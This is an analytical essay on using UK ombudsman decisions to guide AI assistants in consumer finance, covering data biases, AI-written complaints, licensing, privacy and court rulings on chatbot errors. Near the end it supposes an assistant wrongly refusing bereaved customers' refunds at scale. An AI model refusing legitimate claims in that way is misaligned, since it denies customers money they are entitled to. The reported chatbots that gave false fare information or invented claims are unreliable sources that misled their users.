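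A proper test would compare similar complaints about the same product against firms with many cases and firms with few. No such study seems to have been published for the UK service.

### When one event dominates

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) resolved more than 7,000 motor finance complaints between October and December 2025, about one in eight of its cases, and upheld none of the group it was closing. If the service upheld 31% of its other cases, the overall rate would be about 27%, which matches the figure it published. The motor finance complaints therefore lowered the overall rate by four points without any change in how the service decided other complaints. The effect was the same size in April to June 2026, when the rate was 26% overall and 30% without motor finance.

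These cases are also a skewed sample of motor finance disputes. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), it has been closing complaints where the dealer had no say over the commission or interest rate, there was little or no commission, or the customer paid no interest. Many of the others are waiting for the outcome of legal challenges. The service expects lenders to compensate customers without its involvement, now that the regulator has set out how to resolve these complaints (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Plans and Budget 2026/27*, 2026). The database could therefore end up with many failed motor finance complaints and few successful ones, because many customers whom lenders compensate would never appear in it. A model trained on the decisions might learn that motor finance customers are usually wrong.

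The service planned to resolve 266,500 cases in 2026/27, including 60,000 about motor finance, according to Finance Connect's *FOS to resolve 60,000 motor finance commission cases* (2026). By Daley's figures, payment protection insurance cases raised the overall uphold rate from 43% to 47% in early 2011 and from 29% to 34% in late 2017.

### Hindsight and the missing good examples

An ombudsman judges a decision already knowing how it turned out. More than half of the 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025/26 concerned fraud and scams, and in many of these the customer argues that the bank should have stopped the payment. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 similar payments, each for a few thousand pounds to somebody the customer has not paid before, and 20 of them turn out to be scams. Only those 20 are likely to lead to complaints that the bank did too little. A model trained on them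 alone would classify every such payment as a scam, though only one in 500 is. It might then delay thousands of legitimate payments, such as those for a car.

The decisions also deal mostly with putting things right afterwards, often with money. A model could learn to treat fairness as a question of how much to pay, when the customer might have needed only a clear explanation in the first week.

The decisions contain many examples of what to avoid and few of a firm doing something well. If a lender refunds a widow's £12 when she first writes, there is no decision to publish. A decision rejecting a complaint may describe acceptable conduct, but usually in a case where the customer was unhappy enough to spend months arguing.

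### Country, sector and date

British ombudsmen judge fairness by British expectations. Credit card companies in the UK commonly charge £12 for a late payment because the Office of Fair Trading said in 2006 that it would presume higher charges to be unfair. American companies have typically charged about $30. A decision that treats £12 as a normal fee is little help in judging an American company's fee.

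The service also covers only finance, and some kinds of finance much more than others. Of the 110,500 complaints it received between April and September 2026, 74,900 were about banking and credit, 25,800 were about insurance and only 3,600 were about pensions, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). The uphold rate varies widely by product, from 7% for critical illness cover to 57% for credit card balance transfers in April to June 2026, though both figures come from small numbers of cases. Some products are almost absent, such as "buy now, pay later" agreements, which customers have been able to bring complaints about only since 15 July 2026.

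The decisions also lag behind changes in standards. Many in the database concern events from before the Consumer Duty existed. Hughes (2026) reports in *FOS believes it is still 'too soon' to judge Consumer Duty impact* that, three years after the Duty took effect, the service still thought it too early to tell whether the Duty had reduced complaints about home and travel insurance.

### Complaints written with AI

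AI models now help write many of the complaints that ombudsmen read. The largest study, *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The researchers compared word patterns across the whole collection to estimate how much of the text a model had written or substantially changed. They did not try to identify which individual complaints involved AI.

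Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the method estimated 1.5%, which must be mostly false alarms. The estimate reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. It may have levelled off because fewer people were starting to use AI, or because newer models' writing was harder to detect. These figures are more than two years old, and the share today is probably much higher.

AI use was more common in highly urban areas (18.2%, compared with 10.9% elsewhere) and slightly more common in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%, compared with 17.4%). Liang and colleagues suggest that AI might help people who struggle to make themselves heard, but they did not measure whether it improved anyone's result.

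A British study by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, found a different pattern (Rose, 2026, in *LeO*). In its survey of 2,196 adults, 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year. Of these, 54% had used AI to help, including 70% of under-35s but only 16% of over-55s. People with more education and higher incomes were more likely to use it. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Liang and colleagues compared areas, not individuals, and the people who complain in areas with few graduates may themselves be graduates.

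Of the survey respondents who asked an AI whether to complain, the AI influenced 47% not to and 32% to go ahead. At most about 260 people in the survey had used AI, so these percentages are imprecise. But they suggest that chatbots already affect which disputes reach an ombudsman, and nobody knows how good their advice is. A chatbot trained on published decisions, in which most complaints fail, might discourage people with good complaints. Their cases would then be missing from the decisions used to train later models.

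AI may also affect which cases get published. The Financial Ombudsman Service told the FCA that in some types of case, heavy use of AI had made people more entrenched and affected how many asked for a final decision. These disputes could therefore take up a growing share of the database. Some paid representatives have replied to a six-to-eight-page provisional decision with about 200 pages containing multiple errors.

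Ombudsmen have responded to AI-assisted complaints mostly with advice. The service has given its case handlers guidance on AI and warns customers that inaccurate or irrelevant material may cause delays. Ireland's public-sector ombudsman asks for a simple account in the person's own words. Its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* accepts AI for organising thoughts or improving grammar, but says that cases with long AI-written documents generally take longer. The Legal Ombudsman's *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026) advises law firms on how to handle such complaints. None of the three bans AI, and a ban would be hard to enforce because AI use is hard to identify. The Legal Ombudsman found signs of AI in 51% of the files it reviewed, but those signs included heavy use of bold text, which people also produce without AI.

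The main difficulty for a developer is that the wording of a complaint is now weaker evidence about the person who sent it. Models can respond to wording as well as facts, so a model trained on older complaints may misjudge customers who used a chatbot to polish their messages.

### What corrections can and cannot repair

Some of these biases matter only for certain uses. The large number of disputed cases may help a developer who wants to know where ombudsmen draw the line between fair and unfair conduct. But a developer who wants to know how often a lender should refund late fees needs a representative sample, which the database does not provide. The table gives a practical correction for each bias.

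| Bias | Correction | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual complainants | Give more weight to groups that rarely reach the ombudsman | Says nothing about people who never complained |
| Missing settlements | Add complaints that firms upheld themselves | No independent person judged them |
| Experienced firms | Compare similar complaints across firms | Strong cases that firms settled privately stay missing |
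| One dominant event | Limit the number of decisions about it | Does not add the successful claims that lenders paid directly |
| Hindsight | Include only what the firm knew, and add similar cases that ended well | The ombudsman still knew the result when judging the firm |
| Focus on compensation | Record what the firm should have done earlier | Often the decision does not say |
| Little good conduct | Write examples and have people judge them | No real dispute has tested them |
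| Country and sector | Add decisions from other schemes, with labels | Many sectors have no ombudsman |
| Changing standards | Set a date limit based on when the events happened | Leaves few decisions on the newest rules |
| AI-written complaints | Restate the facts in plain language | Cannot recover complaints that a chatbot discouraged |

Developers can easily expect too much of reweighting, the most mathematical of these corrections. Suppose that 40% of the customers whose late-fee complaints a lender rejects are over 55, but only 20% of those who go on to the ombudsman are. The ombudsman upholds 50% of the older customers' complaints and 25% of the others', or 30% overall. To match the age mix of everyone whose complaint the lender rejected, the developer counts each older customer's case twice and each other case as three-quarters of one, which raises the rate to 35%.

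The 35% figure is right only if the older customers who gave up had complaints as strong as those who persisted. If they gave up because their complaints were weaker, the figure is too high, and no weighting by age will fix it. The lender could check by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of the complaints it rejected. An outside developer can't weight by age at all, because the database does not list customers' ages.

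Added examples of good conduct should include honest refusals as well as refunds, in roughly the proportions that the lender's own messages call for. Some of the people who judge these examples should come from outside the lender, since its staff may be used to practices that customers would find unfair.

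## May developers reuse the decisions, and what authority do they have over AI?

Anyone can read the Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions online for free, but developers may need permission to copy them into an AI system. According to its *Legal information*, the service owns the copyright in everything on its website unless it states otherwise. Visitors may download and print extracts for personal use, but they need prior permission to reproduce the material or to store any part of it in a "public or private electronic retrieval system".

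If a lender stores past decisions for its AI assistant to search, that store looks very much like a private electronic retrieval system. The terms do not mention AI training, but a training set also consists of copies.

UK copyright law lets people copy works for computational analysis if they have lawful access and their sole purpose is non-commercial research. A website's terms cannot override this exception. A university that tests models on the decisions could probably rely on it, but a bank or an AI company building a product could not. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, however, so a developer's staff can read the decisions and write guidance in their own words. Anyone who wants to do more should ask the service for permission. It has some reason to agree, because it shares its approach partly to help firms deal with complaints early.

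### Licences for court and tribunal judgments

The National Archives publishes judgments on the Find Case Law website. Anyone may copy the judgments and include them in commercial products. But The National Archives' *When you need permission* requires a further licence, which is free, for "computational analysis". This includes searching the records in bulk with software, text mining and training AI. A lender could quote a judgment in its guidance without applying for the licence, but would need it to train a model on thousands of judgments.

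Applicants answer 29 questions and accept nine principles as licence terms, according to The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence*. They must guard against bias, keep the text of judgments out of search engines, and regularly check that they have the current version, because courts sometimes revise or withdraw judgments. The last requirement is a problem for anyone who trains a model, because training is hard to undo.

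Most applicants seem to succeed. The National Archives' *Find case law licenses* shows that by about April 2025 the Archives had granted 34 five-year standard licences and six one-year licences for riskier research. One licensee planned to train or fine-tune a language model on selected legal data. The Archives had refused only one applicant, who wanted to build a tool that would answer yes or no when a member of the public asked whether somebody had a serious criminal record. The National Archives' *Transactional and R&D licences* gives several reasons for the refusal, including that the collection is incomplete, so a "no" would not prove that the person had no such record. An assistant that told customers no ombudsman had ever upheld a complaint like theirs would make the same mistake.

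The Cambridge Law Corpus, a research collection of UK cases, has tighter limits on use. It held over 320,000 cases by January 2025 (Steffek and Sargeant, 2025, *The Cambridge Law Corpus*). Only researchers can use it, and those at universities have to provide a research plan and ethical approval.

Östling, Sargeant and colleagues (2023) restrict access to *The Cambridge Law Corpus* mostly to protect the people in the judgments, whom UK courts usually name. Copyright is a lesser reason, since they regard UK judgments as free to reuse under a general government licence. The project relies on exemptions in data protection law for research in the public interest, so it does not have to contact everyone mentioned in the cases. A company building a product could not rely on the same exemptions. Researchers must also agree not to identify people or companies, which would rule out a study that named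 the employers who lose most often. Xie and colleagues built their employment tribunal dataset from the corpus and planned to release it through the corpus's website, so a commercial developer should expect similar limits there.

### Could someone identify the complainants?

The Financial Ombudsman Service leaves out complainants' names and tries to write its decisions so that nobody can recognise the complainants. But a decision names the firm and may give dates, sums of money and details of an illness. The National Archives warns its licensees about "jigsaw identification", which means combining pieces of information to work out who an anonymous person is.

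When Wills & Trust challenged the decision about the Booths, for example, the High Court's judgment gave their surname along with the firm, the dates and the sums, so anyone who reads both the judgment and the decision can match them. The judgment about Mr McCulloch's life insurance also describes his dementia.

Few complaints reach a court, but someone could use death notices and social media posts to find details left out of the decisions on other complaints. An acquaintance of Mr T, the invented customer with the £12 late fee, might recognise him from the date of his mother's death and the name of his card company.

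Nobody seems to have measured how many complainants a stranger could identify from the decisions. With the service's agreement, researchers could take a sample of decisions and count how many complainants they can identify using an AI model with web access. They would need to repeat the test as models improve, because a search that once took an investigator a day may soon cost a few pence.

UK data protection law covers information about anyone who can be identified by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, even if the information doesn't name them. A developer who copied decisions about identifiable people would need a lawful basis, with stricter conditions for details about health. The developer might also have to delete a person's data on request.

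The National Archives also distinguishes publicly available information from readily available information. Very few people will ever open a particular decision among 400,000, but many more could learn its details if an assistant repeated them to customers.

Developers can reduce the risk fairly easily. For an assistant to learn from Mr T's case, the training data needs to include that his mother died 18 days before the payment was due and which rules applied that year, but not the exact date or the name of the card company. Before releasing a trained model, the developer can also ask it about particular complaints to check that it does not reproduce private details.

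### Public law and company-written specifications

A developer with permission to use the decisions still needs a reason to give them weight. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue that publicly made law has a legitimacy that company-written specifications lack. In a democracy, people can vote for legislators, comment on proposed rules and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. AI companies mostly choose their models' principles with little public input. Law is also more detailed than those principles because courts have tested it in real disputes. When public opinion changes, legislators can change the law, which also changes the standard for AI systems designed to follow it.

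Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a minimum. The law does not address many moral questions, so an AI system could obey every law and still treat people badly. They also accept that strict compliance is sometimes harmful and that some laws are unjust.

Their argument partly supports using ombudsman decisions. Ombudsmen have a mandate from Parliament and must give reasons that a court can review, whereas a company that writes its own specification has no such mandate and need not explain its choices.

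But an ombudsman's mandate covers only individual disputes. If she orders a lender to refund Mr T, her decision binds only that lender and sets no precedent. It is hard to see how it could bind another lender, let alone an AI company in California.

The legitimacy argument is also weakest where the decisions are most useful. If an ombudsman applies an FCA rule, a developer can take the standard from the rule itself, which the regulator made after a public consultation. If the ombudsman goes beyond the rules, as in Mr McCulloch's case, the decision adds something new but rests largely on one person's opinion. Parliament may soon stop ombudsmen from doing this, and a developer could then no longer rely on Parliament's authority for such decisions.

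### Abiri's proposal for AI courts

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes new public institutions to guide AI. Abiri thinks AI systems lack legitimacy because people cannot see how a model reaches a particular answer, and because its values do not come from a political community that has debated them. He accepts that publishing an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets people scrutinise its principles, but says that publication does not explain individual answers and that a private company still chose the principles.

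Under Abiri's proposal, citizens would help draft an AI constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would be required, or given strong incentives, to use it in training every frontier model that operates in the country. Because general principles leave hard cases open, Abiri also proposes public AI courts. Their rulings would form a body of case law that gives developers concrete examples of what the principles require, to use in training their models.

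Abiri calls this a thought experiment. It assumes that AI will greatly change who holds power and that training a model on a constitution works as well as its developers believe. Ombudsmen have the practical advantage that they already exist and have decided a very large number of cases, although those cases were about firms and were decided without any public constitution for AI.

His argument also reveals a problem with borrowing their decisions, because a company that privately chooses which ones to use and how to summarise them is still largely writing its own specification. It could publish the list, explain why it left some decisions out, and invite consumer groups and firms to object. The public would still not have written the standard, but outsiders could see how the company had used the decisions.

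### Decisions as evidence of good practice

Developers can also avoid much of the argument about authority by treating the decisions as evidence of what is fair. A hospital can learn from an inquiry into mistakes at another hospital without being bound by it. A lender can study ombudsman decisions because independent people with access to both sides' papers probably judge fairness better than its own staff do. The lender can disregard a decision that looks mistaken. The weight the decisions deserve then depends on how consistent and unbiased they are.

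This reply works well for a single lender, which needs nobody's permission to refund £12 of its own money. It is less convincing for an AI company whose model serves thousands of businesses. If that company trains its model to refund late fees after a bereavement, it spends lenders' money by a standard they did not choose. If it trains the model to refuse, customers may get the same refusal from every lender they try.

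The AI company could instead set a minimum for everyone, such as never misleading a customer, and let each lender decide how far to go beyond the rules. Lenders could then choose to give their assistants the ombudsman decisions.

### What courts and tribunals have said about chatbots

A few rulings deal with AI systems directly, and the best known also involves a bereavement. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline would not refund the difference.

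In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline owed Moffatt, as a customer, reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

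The ruling is about accuracy. Rivers did not consider whether it was fair to refuse the discount to people who applied after flying, and Air Canada gave him no information about how its chatbot worked. A small-claims ruling also carries little weight elsewhere. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, doubted that small claims courts would set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

A German court has since taken a similar view of a much larger system. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich rejected that argument, treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held the company liable. Google planned to appeal, according to London Mercury's *German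 court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China was more lenient towards a developer in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a university campus and promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan, as City News Service reports. The court dismissed the claim because an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise, and nothing showed that the developer had authorised this one. Users also have to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error harmed them, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed, and advises AI providers to give users clear warnings.

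The Canadian and Chinese rulings conflict less than they seem to. Moffatt, a customer, asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares and lost money by relying on the answer. The Chinese user asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university that the chatbot's company didn't run, and could not show a loss. A lender's assistant is more like the airline's chatbot. If it wrongly told a widow that she had three months to claim a refund, the lender would have trouble blaming the software, at least before a tribunal that reasoned as Rivers did.

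None of the three rulings concerns a chatbot that told the truth but still treated someone unfairly. In the UK, a customer could bring such a case to the ombudsman as a complaint about the lender. The database may therefore come to include decisions that are about AI systems but aren't labelled that way in the listings.

### Where the comparison with firms breaks down

Standards for a lender's conduct apply fairly directly to an assistant acting for the lender, but less well to one acting for somebody else. Suppose the widow has her own AI assistant write to the lender. Ombudsman decisions mostly judge the firm, so they offer little guidance on how hard her assistant may press, or whether it should mention that she missed two earlier payments.

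Kolt and colleagues point out that the law sets different duties for different roles, and they suggest borrowing from agency law, which governs how one person acts for another. An agent should stay within the authority the client has given, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when instructions are unclear. These duties would suit the widow's assistant better than a lender's duties would. Other users are not dealing with a regulated firm. Someone who asks a model for help selling a used car to a neighbour should be honest, but does not owe the neighbour everything a bank owes its customers. Developers should therefore record, for each decision, whose conduct was judged and what duty that party owed.

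A model may also serve customers in dozens of countries. Kolt and colleagues list several ways to choose which country's law applies, including by where the system operates, where its developer is based and where the affected people live. For a late fee, a sensible default is the law of the country whose ombudsman or court could hear the complaint. British decisions could still suggest useful questions in other countries, such as whether the lender knew about the death, but the right answers might differ.

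Misunderstanding the bereavement policy is more serious in an assistant than in a human adviser, because the assistant can make the same mistake with every customer, not just those one adviser deals with. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2,000 bereaved customers a year. The first complains immediately, the lender takes its full eight weeks to respond, and an ombudsman's investigator gives a view 90 days later. By then, the assistant has wrongly refused about 800 customers. Most of them will probably never complain, so the lender should regularly check a sample of the assistant's refusals itself.

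Even a good norm can fail when an AI assistant applies it at scale. Kolt and colleagues warn that lawmakers wrote most laws with human limits and incomplete enforcement in mind. A human adviser who takes a customer's word about a death and refunds £12 does little harm if the customer is lying. But if an assistant believes everyone, people may learn online that mentioning a dead relative cancels any late fee. The lender might then demand death certificates, which would burden customers who really are bereaved. An ombudsman deciding one complaint has little reason to consider this, so the developer has to plan for it, perhaps by having the assistant ask for proof only after a customer's first refund.
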